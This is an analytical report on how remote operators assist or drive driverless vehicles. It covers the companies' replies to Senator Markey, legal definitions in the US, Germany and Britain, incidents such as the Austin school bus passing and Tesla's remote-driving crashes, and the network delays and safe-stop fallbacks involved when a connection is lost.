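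Brettin and colleagues also suggest that driving outside the limits might be acceptable when a person is in imminent danger, or to rescue people in a natural disaster. They still consider it unsafe in these cases and say such uses need further evaluation. An operator allowed to do this would have to judge within seconds, through a camera, whether staying put was more dangerous than moving a vehicle that might not be able to stop safely if the connection failed.

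## Remote assistance as advice, permission or command

A remote operator's click on "road clear" is advice if the driving system may ignore it, permission if the vehicle will not move without it, and a command if the vehicle has to obey it. The operator may not know which she has given, because the button looks the same in each case. The companies that run driverless vehicles almost always call it advice. Whether that is accurate depends on what the vehicle does with her answer and what it would have done without one.

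### One request from start to finish

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo's reply and an earlier post on its website, *Fleet response* (2024), together give the most detailed account of a single request for assistance.

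Suppose a Waymo car comes to roadworks where an odd pattern of cones could mean that the left lane is closed or that both lanes shift to the right. The driving system makes first contact by requesting remote assistance. Nobody at Waymo watches the car in case it gets into trouble. The system may also ask for help when it could confidently continue without it, so Waymo's practice is slightly broader than SAE's definition of remote assistance.

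Remote assistance depends on the vehicle detecting that it needs help. Philip Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a case in which the vehicle did not. A robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' former subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and alerted its operations centre. It then began to pull over without waiting for a reply, with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

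Waymo's software sends each request to an available agent, the company's word for a remote operator, who has passed a test for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the last passenger left the car dirty. The agent at the roadworks sees live video from the exterior cameras, which she can rewind, and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected. The drawing helps her spot the car's mistakes, such as a worker who appears on camera but not in the drawing. Zoox's operators can also hear audio from the vehicle's microphones and see the driving system's planned next move.

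The question is only which lane the cones close. The agent can answer such a narrow question quickly, but it also directs her attention to the cones, so she may not mention the digger reversing behind them.

A remote assistant's answer can replace varying amounts of the car's own planning. The assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it to consider. The driving system remains in control while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says the system resolves the vast majority of these situations before anyone responds.

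If the agent's answer arrives in time, the system checks it against current sensor data. In its reply to Markey, Waymo cites a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it, then sets off once the road clears. The agent then returns to a general pool, usually after a few seconds. If the car still finds no safe way forward, it stays where it is, and roadside staff may have to drive it away.

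Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a remote agent's input as advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". That seems accurate when the car is still moving and can resolve its uncertainty without help. It fits less well when the car has stopped and cannot. If the car then moves only after an agent approves, the approval works as permission, even though the car was free to reject it. The same design can therefore produce either advice or permission, depending on whether the car can proceed without an answer.

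### What the companies told Senator Markey

The seven replies describe quite different powers:

| Company | What remote staff may do | What the driving system does with their input |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice when the lorry requests it | Acts on it only if it finds a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre, or approve one that the vehicle proposes | Checks it, and can reject, adjust or delay it |
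| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path or, in unusual cases, direct the vehicle to move or stop | Does not proceed if it detects a safety risk |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | Overrides input that could create a risk |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car a short way, restart its systems and, as a last resort, drive it slowly | Checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands |
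| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest lanes or paths; a specialist team can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road | Uses or rejects it |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decides whether and how to follow it |

Only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close. A specially trained agent can use it to prompt a car stopped in a traffic lane to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it reaches the shoulder. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

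May Mobility's staff clearly give permission as well as advice. They can approve choices that may take a vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior", so their approval lifts a restriction that engineers set before the trip. At Motional, a vehicle that meets unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends its plan to an operator, who approves it or suggests something else. At both companies the driving system can still reject the manoeuvre afterwards, so the person and the system each have a veto.

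All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not very informative because its cars resolve most of them unaided. That would be a good reason to also publish how many requests received an answer that changed what the car did, but Waymo treats that figure as confidential too.

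Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The vehicles have clearly become better at passing obstacles such as parked lorries relative to other problems, but Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so they may or may not need less help overall.

On the day his office published its findings, Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, and urged the agency to investigate how the companies run remote assistance.

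### The German release

German law formally recognises the remote operator as the "technical supervisor" in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act, which parliament added in 2021. Section 1d defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres, so a company or a computer program cannot fill the role. The vehicle's owner has the duty of supervision but may entrust it to somebody else.

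The supervisor is not a substitute driver. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that the supervisor need not monitor the vehicle constantly, but the system must alert the supervisor when it needs approval or when the supervisor has to deactivate the system.

If a robotaxi in Germany can pass a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line, it must first put itself into a minimal risk condition, because continuing would break a traffic rule. The Library of Congress (2021) lists this among the Act's technical requirements. The vehicle then alerts the supervisor and sends him the information he needs to assess the situation. He approves the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or suggests another. According to the Bundestag's committee text of 2021, he has a legal duty to assess the manoeuvre rather than simply approve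 it.

The vehicle's duty to check for danger, which Shi and colleagues describe, still applies after the supervisor gives his release. He judges whether the lorry justifies crossing the line, and the driving system checks whether the vehicle can cross safely at that moment. Either can keep the vehicle where it is, and the supervisor cannot make it move. He can, however, deactivate it at any time.

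Waymo's published account describes the second of these checks but no general rule that a person must approve a manoeuvre first. Its car can work out a way past the lorry before the agent has finished looking at the pictures, which probably clears the road sooner. In the German design, the vehicle and the traffic behind it wait for the supervisor, but an identifiable person has considered whether to break the rule.

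The German safeguard has a gap, however. The vehicle requests a release only if it detects that continuing would break a rule. If it misclassifies the solid line as dashed, it will overtake without requesting a release.

### Where assistance ends and driving begins

SAE's J3016 standard defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote person gives in response to an event, so that a driverless vehicle can continue its trip. It defines remote driving as "real-time performance of part or all" of the driving task or the fallback. The two definitions can overlap because the driving task includes recognising and classifying what is on the road. An operator who tells a waiting car that the traffic light is green gives it information but also, arguably, performs part of the driving task in real time.

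SAE probably did not intend to count a remote assistant who identifies a traffic light as a driver. Its definition of remote driving mentions only braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear as examples. But the definition covers performing "part or all" of the driving task, and identifying a traffic light is arguably part of that task.

Shi and colleagues' test removes the overlap because it counts an operator as driving only if her input goes to the controllers or actuators at the act stage, whatever equipment she uses. They imagine an operator with a steering wheel and pedals whose vehicle has stopped for a strange object. She steers as if to drive straight over it, but the software uses her input only as a sign that she considers the object harmless. The vehicle then drives itself, so her input counts as assistance. By the same reasoning, a mouse click that goes straight to the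 brakes counts as remote driving.

Engineers can apply this test to a design before anyone builds it. Outsiders will find it harder to apply, because they would need to know how the software handles each kind of input. The test may also be difficult to apply when a single neural network turns camera images into steering commands, because such a system has no clear boundary between planning and acting.

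The British definition concerns the person's task. Someone who monitors a vehicle in order to make immediate safety-critical interventions is driving, even if she never touches a control. An operator ready to press a stop button would count as a driver for as long as she watched. The companies' insistence that their staff do not continuously monitor vehicles therefore matters much more under this definition than under the other two.

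| What the remote operator does | SAE J3016 | Shi and colleagues | British definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that a worker is waving the vehicle on, then turns to another request | Assisting | Assisting | Not driving |
| Draws a path that the vehicle checks and follows | Assisting | Assisting | Driving only if she watches in order to intervene |
| Watches one vehicle, ready to press an emergency stop | Unclear | Depends on where the vehicle processes the stop command | Driving |
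| Steers and brakes in real time | Driving | Driving | Driving |

The operator with the stop button is hard to classify under J3016 because watching the road is part of the driving task, but the driving system is already doing it. Waymo's creeping tool is also hard to classify, because an agent who prompts a car to move at a fixed steering angle chooses its direction and when it starts moving. Under Shi and colleagues' test, the classification depends on whether the driving system treats the prompt as a plan to check or passes it directly to the steering.

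### Koopman's argument

Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, thinks the companies draw the boundary in the wrong place. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A driving system sends some questions to a person because it cannot settle them reliably by itself.
2. Some of those questions concern safety.
3. The vehicle acts on the answers, so a wrong answer can hurt somebody.
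4. Settling such questions is part of driving.
5. The person who answers them is therefore helping to drive, with or without a steering wheel.

Some requests for remote assistance come from cars that cannot manage alone, but Waymo's cars also ask when they could manage without help. Koopman lists questions that remote operators may have to answer, including whether a shape is a person or an optical effect, when to go at a crowded four-way stop, and whether a vehicle may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian.

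After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The student had minor injuries and had already walked to the kerb, so there was little doubt about where the pedestrian was. Moving the car could have been a terrible decision in the Cruise case.

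Koopman supports the third premise with an incident from January 2024. A Waymo robotaxi drove through a red light because of a remote operator's mistaken instruction. A moped rider with a green light on the crossing road fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the robotaxi. Nobody reported an injury.

The fourth premise is the one the companies reject. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo described an agent's answer as "just one additional input" to a system that remains in charge. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, points out that the accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a car's computer for decades, and the person pressing it is still the driver. He accepts that Waymo's agents do not fully operate the cars remotely, but thinks that someone who tells the car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving task.

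He also suggests that a Waymo car might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds during a request for help, then return to Level 4. This is less convincing than his main argument, because a Level 2 car has a human who watches the road throughout and can brake. Waymo's agent considers only one question and cannot brake.

### The companies' reply

The companies answer that the driving system performs the whole driving task before, during and after a request, and that the operator gives it information while the system decides what to do. Zoox adds that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is there, even if the operator's picture is out of date. Aurora says that its lorry would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answered.

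Aurora compares its staff to dispatchers who pass information to human lorry drivers. The comparison is fair in many cases, because a driver who asks a passenger whether the road ahead is closed is still the driver, and the passenger needs no licence to answer.

But the comparison depends on the driver being able to look for herself. If the sun is in her eyes and she sets off because her passenger says the light is green, the passenger has made the key decision, even though the driver still steers and brakes and would stop for a pedestrian she could see. Koopman's argument is strongest for questions like this, which the vehicle sends because it could not answer them from its own sensor data.

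In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD conducted an independent audit at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres. Over several days it checked, among other things, whether the agents were assisting or driving. It confirmed that Waymo's practice followed the best-practice guide of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Aurora says that it led the group's effort to define remote assistance. The audit is good evidence that Waymo's agents do what the industry calls remote assistance, but not that the industry's definition is right, which Koopman disputes.

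The companies have a good point about path suggestions. If an operator draws a path through a cyclist, the driving system detects the cyclist with its own sensors and can reject the path. Waymo says it tests this with every software release. An operator who can only propose paths to a system that checks them against detected obstacles has much less power over safety than Koopman's wording suggests.

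### Advice that removes an obstacle

The check on path suggestions works only while the driving system still registers the obstacle. Shi and colleagues note that when an operator tells the vehicle that an area is drivable after it has detected something there, the input "may lead the DAS to ignore a previously detected object" (DAS is their abbreviation for the driving automation system). The system's collision avoidance may then no longer protect whatever it detected.

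A robotaxi might stop at night for a person in dark clothes who has collapsed on the road but looks like a shadow on the remote operator's screen. If the operator draws a path across the shape, the driving system rejects it because it runs through an obstacle. If she instead answers "shadow" to a question about what the shape is, the system may delete the obstacle from its model of the road. It then plans the same path itself and detects no conflict.

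Both answers would send the vehicle over the same spot, but the one that sounds more like mere information is more dangerous because it disables the check the companies rely on.

A reader who commented on Koopman's article proposed letting the operator tell the vehicle to restart, while a simple, separate collision-avoidance function would still brake for anything solid. This would help if the operator's answer could not change the data that the function uses. But operators exist partly to clear false alarms, and if nobody could overrule the function, the vehicle would keep stopping for those alarms.

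Combining sensors could reduce the problem. A shadow returns no lidar echo of its own, so engineers might let the operator dismiss an object that only the cameras have detected, but not one that the lidar has also detected. This would work only if the software gave the lidar enough weight. Koopman recalls a Cruise vehicle that hit a city bus, apparently because its camera-based behaviour took priority over lidar detections of the bus.

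Shi and colleagues have a different safeguard. They treat a drive into an area that the system would not have entered by itself as outside its operating limits, and they require the operator to monitor the vehicle continuously throughout. Under their test she is still only assisting, because the vehicle processed her answer at the sense stage. But under the British definition she would be driving if she monitors the vehicle so that she can intervene.

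A company whose operators may dismiss detected objects therefore faces an awkward choice. It can make the operator stay and watch, which would make her a driver in Britain, or it can send her to the next request, which leaves nobody guarding against her mistake. Koopman seems to be right about answers of this kind, and the companies' assurance that the system will refuse bad advice is too broad. The companies have the stronger argument about suggested paths.

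### A school bus in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Texas officials had found that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. About a month later, a Waymo car passed another school bus after it sent a question about the bus to a remote assistant.

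NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop.

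Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

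In this case the driving system first acted correctly, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. Markey's office concluded that the car had relied on incorrect information and that the incident casts doubt on the companies' promise that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The NTSB reports that the car moved off after the answer, but it has not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo's cars often resolve their own questions, so this one might have driven on anyway, though this is not very likely.

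If the operator's answer did decide the matter, the car's power to reject advice was of little use here. A driving system can refuse a path that runs into a detected cyclist because it has better evidence than the operator. The Waymo car sent its question either because its own evidence was inconclusive or to get a second opinion. If the evidence was inconclusive, the car had no firm basis for rejecting a "No".

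Collision avoidance would not have closed this gap either, even though the car may well have been ready to brake for any child in its path. School bus law protects children who have not yet stepped into view, including those hidden behind the bus, by keeping traffic still. A car that moves off and relies on its brakes removes that protection. The German rule on releases might not have helped, because a vehicle that accepts the answer "No" no longer has any basis for detecting that it is about to break the law.

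Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an old picture. A missing US licence looks unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo says the agents with foreign licences are in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter either, because the bus and the car were both standing still. A simple mistake by a person working quickly seems more plausible.

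The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that the agent did not think it was a school bus or had missed the lights and stop arms, and the car could not distinguish between the two. If the system had already classified the vehicle as a school bus with high confidence, separate prompts would have exposed the disagreement.

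Wrongly reporting that the signals are off is also much more dangerous than wrongly reporting that they are on. The first mistake may let the car drive past children who are crossing the road, while the second only makes it wait a little longer. Waymo could therefore accept a "yes" from one agent but require a second agent to confirm a "no" before the car moves. The NTSB is still investigating the Austin cases, including a further passing on 25 March that Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported, and intends to issue safety recommendations.

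## Remote driving and the loss of the connection

A remote assistant answers questions while the driving system keeps driving, but a remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle herself. While the vehicle is moving, its safety therefore depends on her and on the mobile network that connects them. If the network fails, she can no longer control the vehicle, whatever authority the company has given her.

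### From the camera to the wheels

Cameras on the vehicle film the road, and an onboard computer compresses the video and sends it over a mobile network such as 5G. Software at the control centre displays the video on the operator's monitors. She drives using a steering wheel and pedals much like those in a car, and the network carries her commands back to a controller on the vehicle, which operates the steering, throttle and brakes. She cannot feel the vehicle lurch or the road surface change, and she sees only what the cameras show.

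The controller can limit the remote driver's actions by overriding her with automatic emergency braking or by holding the vehicle below a set speed. Brettin and colleagues describe a design by Neumeier and Facchi that lowers the permitted speed as the network connection worsens. It takes account of the distance to the vehicle in front, the braking distance and any bends, and it plans routes only along roads with good enough coverage. Another design requires a "free corridor", which is enough clear road ahead for the vehicle to brake to a halt if the connection drops.

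Shi and colleagues discuss a German working group's distinction between two uses of remote driving. In continuous remote driving, a person drives the whole trip from a distance, and the vehicle may have no automated driving system. In event-based remote driving, a Level 4 system drives until it meets something it cannot handle, signals a person to drive past it, and then resumes. Vay, a Berlin company that employs one of Brettin's co-authors, develops and operates remotely driven vehicles. Of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey, only Tesla lets its staff drive remotely, and only when a car is stuck.

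### Tesla's last resort

In a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026, Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy and business development, wrote that remote staff may take direct control as the "final escalation maneuver", after every other kind of intervention has failed. According to TechSpot, they can take over only at 2 mph or less, and may then drive at up to 10 mph if the driving system grants them access. Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes Ahead and Admits Its Robotaxis Are Sometimes Fully Human-Controlled* adds that the staff work in Austin and Palo Alto and must have held a US driving licence for at least three years.

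These conditions make remote driving a way to recover a stuck car. An operator who notices that a Tesla is about to hit someone at 30 mph cannot take control, because the car has to slow almost to a halt first. The driving system must also allow her access. If it blocks her, perhaps because it detects a poor connection, she cannot drive the car off a level crossing even if she can see a train coming.

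By November 2026 Tesla had reported five crashes to NHTSA in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* added two from August:

| Date and place | Speed | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb |
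| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph | A construction barricade |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope |
| August 2026, Dallas | 0.4 mph | A parked SUV, in a gap beside a concrete mixer |
| August 2026, Austin | 1 mph | A dumpster in an alley |

In the first two crashes, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* reports that the monitor had minor injuries after the July crash. The August crashes damaged only property.

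Crash reports include only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in them did so doesn't show how risky takeovers are. Measuring that risk would also require the number of takeovers that ended safely, since five crashes would be alarming in fifty takeovers but not in fifty thousand. Tangermann reports in *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* that Tesla refused to tell Markey how often its staff take over because it considers the number a trade secret.

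Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in total in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), and found no remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Those two companies say their staff do not drive remotely, so the comparison does not show how well Tesla's staff do it.

More importantly, Motorhead found that Tesla reported all five crashes with its driving system "verified engaged", and that two of the reports did not mark a remote operator in the field for the driver. The January report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, has the "verified engaged" entry above a narrative in which a "teleoperator took over vehicle control". A researcher who used only the engagement field would blame the software for a crash that a person caused. Regulators would therefore need a reliable entry to know who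 was driving, especially for a vehicle with no driver's seat.

### Germany's ordinance on remote driving

Germany has an ordinance specifically for remote driving, the StVFernLV of July 2025, which took effect that December for five years. It lets companies put remotely driven vehicles on public roads within an approved area of operation. According to Brettin and colleagues, a company has to define that area by geography and network coverage, and specify the weather, times of day and traffic in which it will operate. They think the ordinance could allow remote driving on roads with speed limits of up to 80 km/h, several times Tesla's maximum.

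The vehicle must also be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the ordinance does not specify in detail how that function should work. This is a large gap because the ordinance covers vehicles that may have no driving system. Even a car that relies on a person for the entire trip must be able to stop safely without her.

The remote driving rules resemble Germany's regulation for Level 4 vehicles but do not explicitly address them. The Level 4 rules leave the driving to the vehicle, so neither set of rules clearly covers a robotaxi that drives itself across a city but needs a person to drive it for only a hundred metres.

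### How far the vehicle travels before it brakes

Suppose a remote driver is driving a vehicle along a street at 40 km/h, or about 11 metres a second, when a child steps into the road. The video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the driver, and the vehicle moves almost 3 metres in that time. The driver takes a second to press the brake, while the vehicle moves another 11 metres, and the command takes 250 milliseconds to travel back. The vehicle travels about 17 metres in total before it starts to brake, unless an onboard system brakes first.

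distance before braking = speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay)

The 250 milliseconds is a real figure. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey gives Waymo's average one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff overseas. Waymo uses these connections for remote assistance and says it has never driven a car remotely, so the figures show only what a large company's network can do. The table assumes the same delay in both directions and a reaction time of one second:

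| One-way delay | 10 mph (16 km/h) | 40 km/h | 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a driver in the car) | 4 m | 11 m | 22 m |
| 150 ms | 6 m | 14 m | 29 m |
| 250 ms | 7 m | 17 m | 33 m |
| 500 ms | 9 m | 22 m | 44 m |

Braking from 40 km/h takes another 15 metres at the moderate deceleration of 4 m/s² used earlier for the vehicle in fog. The remote driver in the example therefore needs about 32 metres to stop, against 26 for an equally alert driver on board. The vehicle could hit and kill the child in those extra 6 metres, but it covers most of the distance before braking while the remote driver reacts. A remote driver who has just connected and is still working out the scene may take much longer than a second to react.

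The delay can differ between the two directions. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 80 milliseconds back, perhaps because video contains far more data than a steering command. A company that quotes only the faster direction would understate the total delay.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites research from 2019 suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but does not specify whether the delay is one-way or round-trip. If it is round-trip, a remote driver with Waymo's average domestic connection would already be at the threshold. No federal standard sets a maximum delay for remote assistance. In March 2026, Markey's office announced that he would introduce legislation with standards for delay.

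### Typical delays and the worst moment

The mean or median delay is a poor guide to the delay when the connection is at its worst. If the median is 250 milliseconds, half of the messages arrive within that time, but the others could take any amount of time longer.

If a vehicle sends 30 images a second for ten minutes and 99.9% arrive on time, 18 of the 18,000 are late or lost. These would hardly matter if they were scattered over the trip, but 18 in a row would freeze the operator's screen for 0.6 seconds, in which a vehicle at 40 km/h travels almost 7 metres. The on-time rate would be 99.9% in both cases. An image that never arrives also has no delay to measure, so a careless analyst might leave it out of the statistics.

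Late messages probably come in clusters, because a single cause can delay several in a row. A vehicle may drive behind a tall building or reach the edge of a mast's range, or thousands of people leaving a stadium may start using their phones. Operators can usually adjust to a short, constant delay by steering a little earlier. Sudden changes in the delay, which engineers call jitter, are harder to allow for.

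The worst-case delays that companies reported to Markey's office are well above their averages. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500, and Zoox reported a worst case of 333. Tesla and Aurora gave neither figure. The omission matters more for Tesla, whose staff drive its vehicles, than for Aurora, whose staff only advise its lorries. A worst-case delay covers only messages that arrive, so a company would also have to report how often the connection drops and for how long.

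A company can connect a vehicle to two mobile networks at once, which helps if only one fails. Brettin and colleagues doubt that this could ever guarantee a connection, because the connection depends on masts that the vehicle's maker does not control and on how many other people are using them. Two networks may also share a mast or a power supply.

### When the connection drops in roadworks

Brettin and colleagues build their argument on the roadworks case described earlier, in which the connection drops while an operator is guiding a vehicle outside its operating limits. She can no longer see or steer, and the driving system is not designed to work there.

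The vehicle is then in what Brettin and colleagues call an "undefined state". It might hit a worker or another vehicle, or brake as hard as it can and be hit from behind. A rule that ranks the operator above the driving system, or the reverse, does not help here. The operator may still have authority over the vehicle but cannot exercise it, and if authority passes to the driving system, the system may be unable to use it.

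The vehicle first has to detect that the connection has failed. A missing message could mean a failed connection or a short delay, so engineers must choose how long the vehicle waits before it acts. If it waits a tenth of a second, it may stop for every brief interruption. If it waits a full second at 40 km/h, it drives 11 metres on the operator's last command. If that command was to steer left around a cone, the vehicle could still be steering left when it should be steering right.

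The operator and the vehicle may also detect the problem at different times. If only the connection from the vehicle fails, her video freezes while her commands still get through, and she may go on steering by an old image. A time stamp on each image would let the software warn her, and the vehicle could reject commands based on images older than a set limit. If only the connection to the vehicle fails, she still sees live video, but the vehicle doesn't receive her commands.

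In some designs, the vehicle responds before the connection is lost. Brettin and colleagues cite Zhang's proposal that the vehicle should anticipate a loss and prepare for it while the operator still has control. After the loss, a "self-survival function" should stop the vehicle, pull it over or drive it to safety, depending on how long the loss lasts. A vehicle that slows as its signal weakens will be moving more slowly when the signal disappears. This would not help if the connection failed without warning, for example because a mast lost power or somebody jammed the signal.

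### Why the vehicle cannot simply brake

The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line, which requires working brakes but no cameras or map. In 2025 Brettin, Markus Maurer and two other researchers simulated this on an urban road with another vehicle following, varying how hard the vehicles braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. Under their assumptions, there was a high probability of a rear-end collision even at the deceleration a human driver would normally use, so they concluded that straight-line braking can be unsafe.

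A remotely driven vehicle that brakes when it loses its connection can be hit from behind. For example, two vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, 15 metres apart, when the one in front loses its connection and brakes at 4 m/s². The driver behind brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react, and travels 21 metres in that time. Both vehicles need the same distance to stop once they brake, so he would need a gap of at least 21 metres to avoid hitting the vehicle in front. With a gap of 15 metres, he hits it. If he had reacted in one second, he would have stopped about a metre short of it.

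A remotely driven vehicle that loses its signal may brake suddenly on a clear road, when the driver behind can see no reason for it. A driver inside the vehicle may also brake suddenly, but usually for something the driver behind can see, and can check the mirror first.

Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time to react but lengthens the stopping distance. From 40 km/h, the vehicle would stop in about 8 metres at 8 m/s² and in about 31 metres at 2 m/s². In roadworks, a vehicle that travels 31 metres with nobody watching the road could go through a row of cones and into a crew. The safer choice depends on whether there is a worker in front or a lorry behind, and a vehicle that brakes blindly cannot detect either. A vehicle that brakes in a straight line may also leave its lane on a bend.

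Brettin and colleagues therefore do not count blind braking as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well. They argue that a minimal risk manoeuvre has to take account of the vehicle's surroundings. BSI Flex 1886, a British guide to remote operation published in 2023, similarly calls a straight-line stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". It asks for enough onboard self-driving capability to carry out a low-risk manoeuvre when the connection fails. An ordinary lane-keeping system would not be enough, because it needs a driver to supervise it and the only driver has just lost contact.

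### Operating limits for remote operation

Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still make a safe stop by itself. These limits could be wider than the driving system's own and would apply to both remote assistance and remote driving.

The researchers give the example of a fast road in Germany. The driving system can handle the road when it is dry but not in rain, so it can hand over to the remote operator when rain starts. She can drive in rain, and if she loses contact, a function in the vehicle can stop it safely. Nothing on board can make a safe stop in snow, so the vehicle has to stop when snow starts, even if the operator can see well and wants to continue. A regulator might therefore permit the vehicle to use the road in summer and forbid it in winter, when snow is likely.

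The operator's authority would depend on what the vehicle could do without her. The vehicle has to begin its safe stop, or hand control back to the driving system, before it leaves the wider limits. Brettin and colleagues recognise that an operator might cross those limits by mistake or on purpose, and they advise against making it possible for her to do so.

The function that stops the vehicle could be part of the driving system or separate from it. Some favour a dedicated function with no other task, whereas ISO 23793-1, an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, treats it as part of the driving system. A separate function could be easier to build because it would only have to find somewhere to stop and get there without hitting anyone. It would not have to interpret a worker's gestures or find a way through roadworks.

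The main advantage is that a dropped connection becomes an expected event with a planned response. Manufacturers would not have to prove that a mobile network never fails, which they could not do. Good coverage would still help keep journeys going, but if the connection became slightly worse, the vehicle could slow down instead of ending the trip.

Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle able to make this stop has what amounts to a Level 4 system, because it has nobody to hand control back to. A company that hired remote drivers as a cheaper substitute for full automation would therefore still have to solve a smaller version of the automation problem.

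### What the proposal rules out

Driving systems tend to need help in places that are hard to understand, such as complicated roadworks, crash scenes and snow-covered streets. A vehicle may also struggle to stop safely by itself there, so the proposal would forbid remote operation in some of the places where it is most needed. Brettin and colleagues accept that this would limit how far remote operation could extend a driving system's range. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would reach a minimal risk condition if they lost contact with remote staff. His office noted that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance.

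The danger of braking blind after losing the connection would depend heavily on speed. A vehicle can stop within about 10 centimetres at 2 mph and about 2.5 metres at 10 mph. If the connection dropped while an operator was edging a car out of an empty dead-end street, blind braking would be unlikely to hurt anyone. Read strictly, the proposal would still forbid the move if the vehicle could not assess its surroundings, which seems excessive. A regulator could reasonably make an exception for walking pace when no traffic is approaching and the vehicle would not stop somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing.

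The case for the proposal is much stronger at 40 or 80 km/h. Even an experienced operator with a clear video feed cannot protect people once the connection is lost. A company that wants the vehicle to continue through motorway roadworks should first have to show that the vehicle can stop there by itself.

If the rule forbids moving a vehicle remotely, somebody has to fetch it. An employee can drive a Waymo car away fairly easily. A vehicle without a steering wheel may need a tow truck and may block a lane until the truck arrives. A company could instead send an employee with a hand-held controller that plugs into the vehicle. Under SAE's standard, a person who drives this way is a remote driver even if she is sitting inside, as long as she is not in the driver's seat and does not use built-in controls. The employee could see the cones and the workers directly and would control the vehicle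 through a cable instead of the mobile network.

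## The minimal risk condition and the choice of where to stop

A lost connection is one of many reasons a driverless vehicle may have to stop before the end of its trip. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list almost 30, including flash ice, a software error and violent behaviour by a passenger. Where the vehicle stops can matter more than the reason, because a robotaxi with a failed sensor is a nuisance in a car park but a serious danger in the middle lane of a motorway. If the vehicle has no manual controls, the driving system usually has to choose the place by itself, before a remote operator has had time to look at the camera images.

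### Stopped, safe or failed

SAE's J3016 standard defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre is how the vehicle gets there. If a robotaxi crosses one lane and stops on the shoulder, the lane change and braking are the manoeuvre, and standing on the shoulder with its hazard lights on is the condition. Either can go wrong without the other. The vehicle might hit a motorcyclist on its way to a safe spot, or brake safely but stop just past a blind bend.

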